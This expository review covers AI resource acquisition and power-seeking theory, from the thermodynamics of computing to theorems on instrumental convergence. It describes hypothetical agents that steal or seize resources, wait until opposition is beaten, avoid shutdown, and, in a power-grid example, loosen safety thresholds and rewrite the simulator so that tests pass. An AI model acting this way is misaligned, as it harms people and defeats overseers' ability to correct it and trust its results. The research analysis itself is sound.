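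The agent can therefore use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit, no matter when it does so. Each bit it erases today leaves it able to erase one fewer in the far future, whereas the 2017 argument implies 10³⁰ fewer. An agent that faced no risk and did not discount the future would be indifferent between computing now and later, and even slight impatience would favour computing now.

According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting starts to pay only when two conditions hold. The agent must control all accessible matter well enough to stop it from wasting negentropy, either internally or by leaking heat into the sky. It must also have used that matter up, so that everything it owns is at one temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between its matter and the cooling sky. If the matter has heat capacity $C$ and its temperature is $x$ times that of the sky, the agent can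 erase

$$N = \frac{C\,(x - \ln x - 1)}{k\ln 2}$$

bits before the two temperatures are equal. At this stage patience matters a great deal. Suppose the matter and the sky start at the same temperature and the sky then cools by a factor of 1,024. In units of $C/(k\ln 2)$, an agent that waits until the end gets 1,016. If it runs its engine each time the sky's temperature halves, it gets about 3.1, and if it does so after every 1% fall, it gets about 0.035. Each early run throws away heat that would have been worth far more later.

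Even then, instead of waiting, the agent can build a large insulated box around empty space and trap the background radiation inside. The box is then a bounded system with its own temperature, so the agent can run an engine between the box and its other matter, putting the entropy into the trapped radiation instead of the open sky. It can repeat this for as long as it can find matter for the walls, including completely inert matter that would have no thermodynamic value in a universe that wasn't expanding. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives a civilization another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

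Bennett and colleagues' objection to the 2017 argument seems right, but it assumes nearly perfect machinery. If an agent's insulation leaks, some of its heat escapes into a 3 K sky, and the case for waiting still holds for that heat. They also leave open whether waiting would be worthwhile at all in a more realistic model, since they ignore the limits of insulation and the thinning of the background radiation.

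### Cold places that already exist

An agent that does send its waste heat away can look for somewhere colder than the sky today. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that very large black holes are far colder. By their formula, a black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. An agent that sent its heat there could erase about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many bits per joule as one that sent its heat into the sky. It could then gain at most a further factor of about 2 × 10¹³ by waiting for the universe to reach its final temperature. Gurses also treats large black holes as cold sinks, though nobody knows how to build a computer that uses one.

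The cold outskirts of planetary systems are easier to reach. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, cites the 2019 reply against waiting and suggests that civilizations devoted to computing may already be computing there. Near the Landauer limit, each joule allows thirty times as much computation at 10 K as at 300 K. But a cold surface gives off heat very slowly, so the radiators must be much larger. By Garrett's figures, radiating one watt takes about 0.001 square metres of radiator at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. An agent with plenty of matter and little energy should compute in the cold, while one with a close deadline or little matter may do better near its star.

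### How impatience and risk change the date

Suppose, nonetheless, that the 2017 assumptions hold and all waste entropy has to go into the sky. Sandberg and colleagues have the temperature falling by a factor of 1.1 × 10³⁰ in 1.4 × 10¹² years. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 69, so the number of erasures per joule grows at a yearly rate of

$$g \approx \frac{69}{1.4\times 10^{12}} \approx 5\times 10^{-11}.$$

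At this rate it takes 14 billion years, about the present age of the universe, for a joule to buy twice as much.

Let $\rho$ be the agent's discount rate and $h$ the yearly risk that it loses its store of energy. For rates this small, both reduce the value of a later benefit exponentially. If the agent spends $E$ joules after $t$ years, the value today is

$$V(t) = \frac{E}{kT_0\ln 2}\,e^{(g-\rho-h)t}.$$

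The agent should wait only if $g > \rho + h$, that is, if the yearly gain from cooling is greater than the discount rate plus the yearly risk of loss. The table compares waiting for the final temperature with spending everything now.

| Discount rate plus risk, per year | Value of waiting 1.4 × 10¹² years, if spending now is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.45 |
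| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |

A discount rate of 10⁻¹⁰ a year reduces the value of a benefit a million years away by only 0.01%, yet it is enough to make the agent spend its energy now. Some other dates in the 2017 paper imply slightly faster cooling, about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, but the discount rate is still higher.

Risk has the same effect on the calculation. If an agent doesn't discount and its yearly risk of losing its energy is just below $g$, it should wait, even though its chance of still having the energy at the end is only about one in 10³⁰. Waiting maximizes expected utility when utility is the total number of operations, though most people would call it reckless.

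Sandberg and colleagues give reasons to expect low discount rates. A mature civilization may have removed most of the dangers it faces, and it could pause its own minds so that a trillion years felt like an instant. Pausing helps only if the agent's utility function discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time.

People also discount because investing a resource now can yield more of it later. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that this reason weakens over very long periods. Since nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so no steady percentage return can last. Cubic growth has a yearly rate of $3/t$ after $t$ years. After a million years that is 3 × 10⁻⁶, still about 60,000 times the yearly gain from cooling. An agent that can expand this fast should invest its energy in expansion before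 storing any.

### Why the agent would not wait for ever

Suppose the sky kept cooling at the same rate for ever, and the agent neither discounted the future nor faced any risk. Whenever it planned to spend its energy, waiting longer would give more operations, so there would be no best plan. If it kept waiting for that reason, it would never compute anything, which is the worst outcome its utility function allows. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

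In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that, in a universe that cools forever, a civilization could process an unlimited amount of information with a finite supply of energy by alternating work with ever longer hibernation. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, point out that this is impossible if the universe settles at a final temperature.

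The final temperature also resolves the paradox. Once the sky stops cooling, the agent gains nothing by waiting longer, so even a slight risk is a reason to begin. An agent with a deadline should start earlier, once the sky has cooled to the lowest temperature at which the agent can run while shedding its waste heat. For the supercluster civilization with 10³³ years to finish, that happens after roughly 260 billion years.

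The agent also has to decide how fast to spend its energy, which raises a milder version of the same problem. While its waste heat sets its temperature, halving its power raises the total number of erasures by about 19%. The gain from slowing down shrinks to nothing as the agent approaches the temperature of the sky, but going slightly slower always helps a little unless there is a deadline. The decay of matter probably imposes one, and Sandberg and colleagues put proton decay at 10³⁴ years or more from now.

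All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant. If it grows stronger with time, the horizon's temperature rises, and the agent can do more computation per joule by computing early. In one such case, Krauss and Starkman find that scattered computers using matter where they find it could do up to 10¹⁰ times as much computation as a central computer that gathers the energy first.

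## Why would an agent take resources from places it does not care about?

The matter in those calculations belonged to nobody, but most useful things on Earth have an owner or an inhabitant, and the agent's utility function may give no weight to either. Omohundro argued that such an agent would take whatever helped its goal, from anyone, unless something gave it a reason not to.

### What a chess robot would want

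Omohundro's chess robot would want money as well as other people's computers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that it could rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. Its utility function counts only games won, so it would choose between a robbery and a paid job by working out which leads to more wins.

The robot also has reason to hurry, because resources it gets early are useful for longer, and whoever gets them first can keep others from using them. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expects such a robot to explore and to try to reach each region before anyone else. If someone already owns a resource the robot wants, it might trade for it or resort to manipulation, theft or murder.

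The same reasoning also supports harmless behaviour, such as writing a better search algorithm, or developing solar or fusion power if that takes fewer resources than stealing energy. Omohundro expects the robot to balance its spending so that an extra dollar for processors would add as many expected wins as an extra dollar for tutors. It therefore has no reason to buy or steal something if the same effort would win more games elsewhere.

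Omohundro writes that agents act on these tendencies "unless something explicitly contradicts them". A utility function that penalized theft would contradict them, and an effective police force could too. He recommends giving machines cooperative goals and creating laws that people can enforce.

### A model with regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology, such as a machine that turns one material into another. The model can also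 include space travel if the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has built a spacecraft.

The agent's utility is a sum over the $n$ regions,

$$U(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ has the same value whatever state the region ends in. Anything it does there is then purely a means to improve other regions.

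A "free lunch" is a series of actions in one region that needs no outside resources, never loses any, and yields new ones at some point. A "cheap lunch" may also tie up some outside resources, as long as the agent gets them back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. They prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources some optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region.
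- Theorem 2: Suppose the cheap lunch also supplies, in time, what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that beats anything it could do there without help. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 3: The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds for an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the best and worst states of the region.

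The proof of Theorem 1 starts with an optimal plan that takes nothing from the region and adds the cheap lunch to it. The other regions end up as before, and the agent is indifferent to this one, so the new plan is also optimal. Because the two plans tie, the agent might still leave the region alone. In Theorem 2, the resources raise the score somewhere else, so the plan that takes them is better.

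Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they make the conditions explicit. But in the theorems, "taking resources" means any action that yields new ones, so putting one solar panel on a bare rock would be enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares needed a more specific model to show that an agent would strip a region completely.

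### The Bit Universe

In the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, but this permanently turns the bit into an X, which represents disorder. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with a separate weight for each region.

Suppose region $a$ holds 0000 and region $h$ holds 1111. Each 1 is worth 1 in $a$ and $w$ in $h$. The agent starts with no energy. The table shows its best result for three ways of treating $h$.

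| Treatment of region $h$ | Region $a$ at the end | Region $h$ at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | XX11 | 1111 | $2+4w$ |
| Burn half of it | X111 | XX11 | $3+2w$ |
| Burn all of it | 1111 | XXXX | $4$ |

If the agent leaves $h$ alone, it has to burn two bits of $a$ to get the energy to flip the other two. With $w=0$ it does not care about $h$, so it burns all of $h$ and scores 4 instead of 2.

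For every two bits the agent burns in $h$, it can burn one bit fewer in $a$ and flip that bit to 1 instead. It therefore spares $h$ only if two 1s in $h$ are worth more than one in $a$, which requires $w>0.5$. At $w=0.4$ the agent cares about $h$ but still burns all of it, because burning it scores 4 and sparing it scores 3.6. Theorem 3 gives the same boundary. The best score in $a$ is 2 without energy from $h$ and 4 with it, and the most the agent can lose in $h$ is $4w$, so the theorem applies when $4>2+4w$, or $w<0.5$.

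An agent that values $h$ highly may still ruin it for the people who live there. Suppose $h$ starts as 0101, which its inhabitants like, and $w=0.6$. The agent's best plan is to burn both 0s in $h$ and one 0 in $a$, then flip the other three bits of $a$. This plan scores 4.2 and leaves $h$ as X1X1. No value of $w$ would preserve 0101, because the agent can always score more by changing a pair of 0s than by leaving them as they are.

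This result depends on the agent valuing only 1s. The general model also allows a utility function that scores region $h$ highest when it stays as it is, and Theorem 3 would not apply if that preference were strong enough. But writing such a function for a real place would require a careful definition of "as it is", because plants grow and people move about and change their minds.

### When more resources do not help

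Behind these results is a simple fact about choice. If $A$ is the set of plans open to an agent and $B$ contains all of $A$ plus some extra plans, then

$$\max_{b\in B}EU(b)\;\geq\;\max_{a\in A}EU(a),$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. An agent can always ignore an option it got for free, so extra options can't lower the best value it can reach. They may not raise it either. A machine that has already proved its theorem gains nothing from another computer.

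In practice, options are rarely free. Small changes to the Bit Universe, with $w=0$, show how costs, delay and retaliation can each reverse the agent's choice:

- Costs: If the agent must spend two units of energy to reach $h$, it has to burn two bits of $a$ first. It can then flip only the other two, so it scores 2, the same as if it had left $h$ alone.
- Delay: If raiding $h$ delays the result by $n$ steps and each step multiplies its value by 0.9, the raid is worthwhile only if $4\times0.9^n>2$. The agent should raid $h$ if this takes up to six extra steps, but not if it takes seven.
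- Retaliation: If there is a probability $q$ that the inhabitants strike back and leave the agent with nothing, the raid has an expected utility of $4(1-q)$. It is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 0.5.

The three theorems leave out most of these drawbacks. A cheap lunch by definition causes no lasting loss, and delay does no harm because only the final state counts. Retaliation is almost impossible in the model. Events in one region can affect another only through the agent's resources, and in any region the agent can lose only the resources it has assigned there. The people in $h$ therefore can't attack what the agent has built in $a$.

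Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their agent is "more or less omniscient" because it finds the best plan however hard that plan is to find. It also exists outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction or an increase in its computing power only crudely. They argue that a less perfect agent would probably take resources from the same regions if it could work out how, but their theorems do not show when it would.

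### Trade, ethics and abundance

Some people expect a powerful agent to treat humans well, or at least leave them alone, for its own reasons. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall bases part of his case on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a 2007 book, Hall gives the example of a skilled worker who can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, who can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and they swap 12 widgets for the eight doohickeys. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work instead of the eight he could have made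 himself.

This shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but the skilled worker could also take Joe's workshop. Trade saves the skilled worker half an hour a day. If Joe's tools and food could support a second skilled worker, seizing them would add eight hours of skilled work a day. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade only while it gains more from trade than it could by force.

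Hall has a better argument, based on what wealth is made of. He cites World Bank figures in which natural resources make up 26% of wealth per person in low-income countries but only 2% in high-income ones. About 80% of the wealth in high-income countries is intangible, mainly people's skills and the quality of their institutions. A thief can't carry those off, and violence tends to destroy them. An agent that depends on skilled people therefore has a strong reason to keep the peace, but an agent that can do all its own work and needs only matter and energy lacks that reason. Hall also warns that AIs may differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead in gathering resources could remove the pressure to cooperate.

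The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced intelligence would foresee retaliation for ignoring everyone else's interests. He wrote in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014) that such behaviour works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also reports an objection that Fox and Shulman made in 2010, that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answers that many diverse agents work better than a single immense one, so sociable behaviour eventually wins even without threats. But he accepts that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to cause trouble.

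Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's original argument is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity. Even then, the threat of retaliation may only make the machine seize resources later. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, points out that an agent facing opposition has reason to wait until it is almost certain to win. The entry also lists strategies that most such agents probably would not adopt, including keeping people alive as trading partners and sparing them because the agent already has enough.

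In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the physicist Frank Tipler argues that AIs and humans will not fight because there are enough resources for both. He writes that humans can live only in a thin shell of air around one small planet, while AIs can expand into the whole universe. He expects AIs to leave the Earth "and never look back", though he also thinks they might take other planets apart.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent would have reason to take the Earth's energy even if more were available elsewhere. It would spare the biosphere only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find this hard to believe, since people already get a surplus from it. By their figures, a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living things hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. The energy stored in living things equals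 only about ten days of sunlight, so an agent would gain much more in the long run from the land they occupy.

The agent would also lose very little by leaving people alone. The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, which receives about 1.5 × 10²¹ joules of sunlight a day. That is about one part in 20 billion of the energy the Sun gives off in that time. An agent that could capture the Sun's whole output would give up that much sunlight if it had even a very slight preference for an undisturbed Earth. Tipler's argument fails for a maximizer that is completely indifferent to people, but abundance makes sparing them a much smaller sacrifice for an agent that cares even a little. The danger is probably greater early on, when the agent still needs local materials to leave the Earth.

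### Goals that leave something out

Designers who care about people would try to put what they value into the agent's utility function, but they might leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm an omission can do. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. A robot pursues a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the person wants, that depends on only some of these attributes.

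The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy because they are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and the robot steadily moves attention from the second pair to the first.

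| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does what the designer hoped, and the true total rises from 16 to 20. The true total then falls to 14.1, below where it started, but the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

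Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed budget to raise a listed attribute. This outcome may not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable, so they also work out when the person is certain to end up badly off.

The paper's main theorem concerns the condition that, for every level of utility $u$, the possible states at least as good as $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level $u$, the person's utility must eventually fall to $u$ or lower whenever an omitted attribute can drop far enough. This is true however the robot raises the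 proxy.

A case with two attributes shows why the shape of the person's preferences matters. Let $x$ be in the proxy and $y$ be omitted, with a shared budget $x+y\leq0$, and let the person's utility be

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}.$$

Each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the person than the one before. At $x=y=0$ the utility is −2. If $y$ can fall to −5, the robot ends at $x=5$ and the utility is about −148. If $y$ can fall to −10, the utility is about −22,000. But if the person's utility were $x+y$, every unit lost from $y$ would be offset by a unit gained in $x$, and the utility would stay at 0 however far the robot went. The theorem does not cover this case, because the set of states with utility 0 is unbounded.

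People probably value most things in the first way. Few would give up all their food for any amount of entertainment. The assumption of a single fixed budget is less secure. A robot with better technology might raise revenue for years without using anything that well-being depends on, and the conflict would begin only when it could no longer do so. The listed attributes may also depend on the omitted ones. A website earns nothing from unhappy users who have left, so a robot that maximized the site's revenue would have some reason to keep users content. In many cases, the lowest possible value also limits the damage. The website in the example never does worse than 14.1, but the lowest value for an attribute such as the number of people alive is zero.

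Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the harm. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, the designer could write a proxy so that any gain in it was also a true gain. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody had written down. Alternatively, the designer could replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the website example, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement because they are scarcest, and the designer should intervene when all four attributes reach 5. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, but it means giving up a fixed objective.

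### How much would a designer have to specify?

A designer could instead try to write a goal so complete that it never needed changing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a lower bound on the information such a goal would have to contain. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. In their model, the designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment fully and maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed before the agent learned about that environment.

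Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, chosen somewhere between two reference points. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best average result the designer could get from an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with random software, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" $\bar V$ is the best average result from a very capable agent whose goal has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable, so they expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and far below $V_0$.

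To avoid catastrophe under their conditions, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's true preferences:

$$I\;\geq\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right),\qquad D(x\|y)=x\log_2\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward when a capable agent pursues the unrelated goal, and $p$ is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, where the average is over the environments it might face.

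The factor $D$ grows as good outcomes become rarer, because picking one out then takes more information. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan that lists safe outcomes in order. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent will go through about a million before it finds one it can bring about.

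Suppose $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma=0.001$ and $p=10^{-9}$. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A company that trains AI systems could easily supply that much data. Marklund and colleagues expect a far higher minimum for a coding agent that runs a company's software, because each outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the plan might need millions or billions of them. But for $D$ alone to reach a terabyte, $\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma$ would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

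The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that people like one future learns nothing about an almost identical one. Real preferences aren't like that, so Marklund and colleagues proved a second version in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The factor $p$ then measures how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that this may barely help, because similar outcomes could be either all possible or all impossible.

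That seems to be the weakest step in the argument. It is plausible for groups of nearly identical records, but people often care about much broader groups, such as all the futures in which the electricity stays on. A capable agent could almost always reach at least one of those. When $p$ is close to 1, so is $1/p$, and the designer needs little more than the information in $D$. How much information a safe goal needs therefore depends heavily on whether an agent can learn such broad categories and apply them correctly in situations nobody has seen before.

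Their example of an electricity grid shows why this is difficult. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outage figures improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is much greater. The company could forbid both tricks once it noticed them, but the agent might find others.

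### Why a less capable agent can be safer

The grid agent needs a lot of skill to do this much damage, because an incompetent one would struggle to get its changes accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent of intermediate skill can do better than one that knows nothing, even if its proxy contains very little information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

To limit the agent, they start with the policies that do best without any information and choose among them at random. The agent may then move away from this starting point to raise its proxy score, but it pays a penalty for doing so. If $P$ is the agent's probability distribution over policies and $P_0$ is the starting one, the agent maximizes

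$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to its starting point, and a large one lets it pursue the proxy almost without restraint. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a value of $\lambda$ with which the agent beats the contemporary value $V_0$. The only further condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others in the true environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

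On the grid, an agent limited in this way might replace a few faulty sensors, which would reduce outages as the company wants. Rewriting the simulator would take the agent much further from its starting point. The theorem does not show how large the gain is or how to find a suitable $\lambda$, so a designer could still set $\lambda$ too high. Developers already use rough versions of this idea when they penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training, or stop training early.

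Limiting the agent also limits the good it can do. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting it keep learning what people want while it works, by asking them when it is unsure and using their feedback. Their bound would not apply to such an agent, because it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

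## Can we predict that an agent will gather resources without knowing its goal?

We can work out from their utility functions why the chess robot and the agent in the Bit Universe want resources. Many people who worry about advanced AI make the broader prediction that a capable agent will gather resources and power whatever its goal is.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that this prediction tends to run together:

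- Goal Realization: some things, such as money or power, would make many different goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: agents with many different goals are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Predicting that an agent will rob banks therefore needs more support than predicting that it will want money, and predicting that it will try to rule the world needs even more. A machine that cares only about digits of pi would not have values like Thorstad's to restrain it, but we can't assume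 that an agent's goal is so simple when we don't know the goal.

Researchers try to predict behaviour from the usefulness of resources by imagining that an agent's goal is drawn at random and asking how often such a goal would favour a given action. Their answers differ, largely because they draw the goal in different ways.

### One end state or a choice of two

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. Every state has a reward, which here means how much the agent values being in it. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest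 total reward, discounted by the factor $\gamma$.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it enters a corridor and then chooses between states B and C, where it also stays for ever. We don't know the agent's goal, so suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. For a very patient agent, only the end state matters. A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is the best choice for two thirds of random rewards.

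A less patient agent also cares about its one step in the corridor. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$ are the rewards of A, B, C and the corridor, going right is better when

$$a<(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max(b,c).$$

The chance that $a$ falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the chance that right is better equals the average of the right-hand side. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, which gives

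$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go either way. At $\gamma=0.9$, the chance of going right is 65%, and it approaches two thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

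Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. In the example, A has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3. Going right is therefore power-seeking, and it is also optimal for most random goals.

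### What "most goals" means in the theorem

Drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1 is an arbitrary choice. Turner and colleagues avoid it by taking any reward function and reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. An action "tends to be optimal" if it is optimal under at least as many of these permutations as the alternative is.

Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 9, 5 and 1 in some order, and the agent is very patient. In two of the six possible orders, the 9 is at A. In the other four it is at B or C, so going right is best.

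The general proof works by swapping states. If left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so right is better under at least as many permutations as left. Right is also better under the permutations in which C is best, which the swap does not produce. The same argument applies whenever relabelling the states turns the agent's options after one action into a subset of its options after another.

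This result applies to many cases of shutdown when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent can reach several other states where it could stay indefinitely, most permutations of a reward function make one of those states better than shutdown. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can either let a ghost kill it immediately or keep running and reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions favour running, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

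The proof applies just as well to a spot in the middle of a room as to shutdown, so it doesn't depend on any special fear of death. A robot with a random goal will probably not end up idling in that exact spot. However, it can cross the spot on its way elsewhere, while it can't pass through shutdown. The theory also predicts some considerate behaviour. For most goals, a robot in a room with a vase does better not to break it straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

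Turner and colleagues show that seeking power, as they define it, is not always the best plan. In one environment, going north keeps three long-run options open and has a power of 3/4, while going northeast keeps only two of them open and has a power of 2/3. Yet northeast is optimal for two thirds of random goals, because going north takes longer to reach the two shared options.

Turner and colleagues' definition of power also counts options the agent doesn't know how to take. By this measure, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some ticket wins. They therefore offer a second version that averages over the policies an agent can find. With five possible end states and evenly drawn rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. An agent can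 therefore gain power by learning, without taking anything from anyone.

In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, and from these they conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They cautioned that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power, because real agents rarely find optimal policies and designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random.

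### From perfect agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally and instead assumes that it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choice to any available outcome. Any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable.

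The fork shows why an agent doesn't have to choose perfectly. If a very patient agent follows the optimal policy 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, it goes right with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 65%. Even an agent that always seeks the worst outcome goes right two thirds of the time, because the worst end state is also equally likely to be A, B or C. But the theorem does not apply to an agent built to go left whatever its goal, because that agent is not retargetable.

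Training, however, does not produce goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has finished training and meets a new situation in which it could shut down. Many reward functions assign the same rewards to everything that happened in training and differ only on states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another unvisited state, one to which the agent can keep returning.

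Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10 once, and the other state gives a reward of 1 on every visit. If the agent could stay in that state and $\gamma=0.8$, staying would be worth 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, so the agent would shut down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 50 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent would stay. At $\gamma=0.95$, staying is worth 20 even before the swap, so the agent would stay active under either reward function. With a high enough discount factor, the swap can turn an agent away from shutdown without changing any reward it received in training.

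This is closer to how developers build AI systems, but it still doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce either goal. The result also requires that the training data not determine the rewards that the swap changes. If developers trained the agent on shutdown itself, the swap would change its training rewards and the proof would no longer apply.

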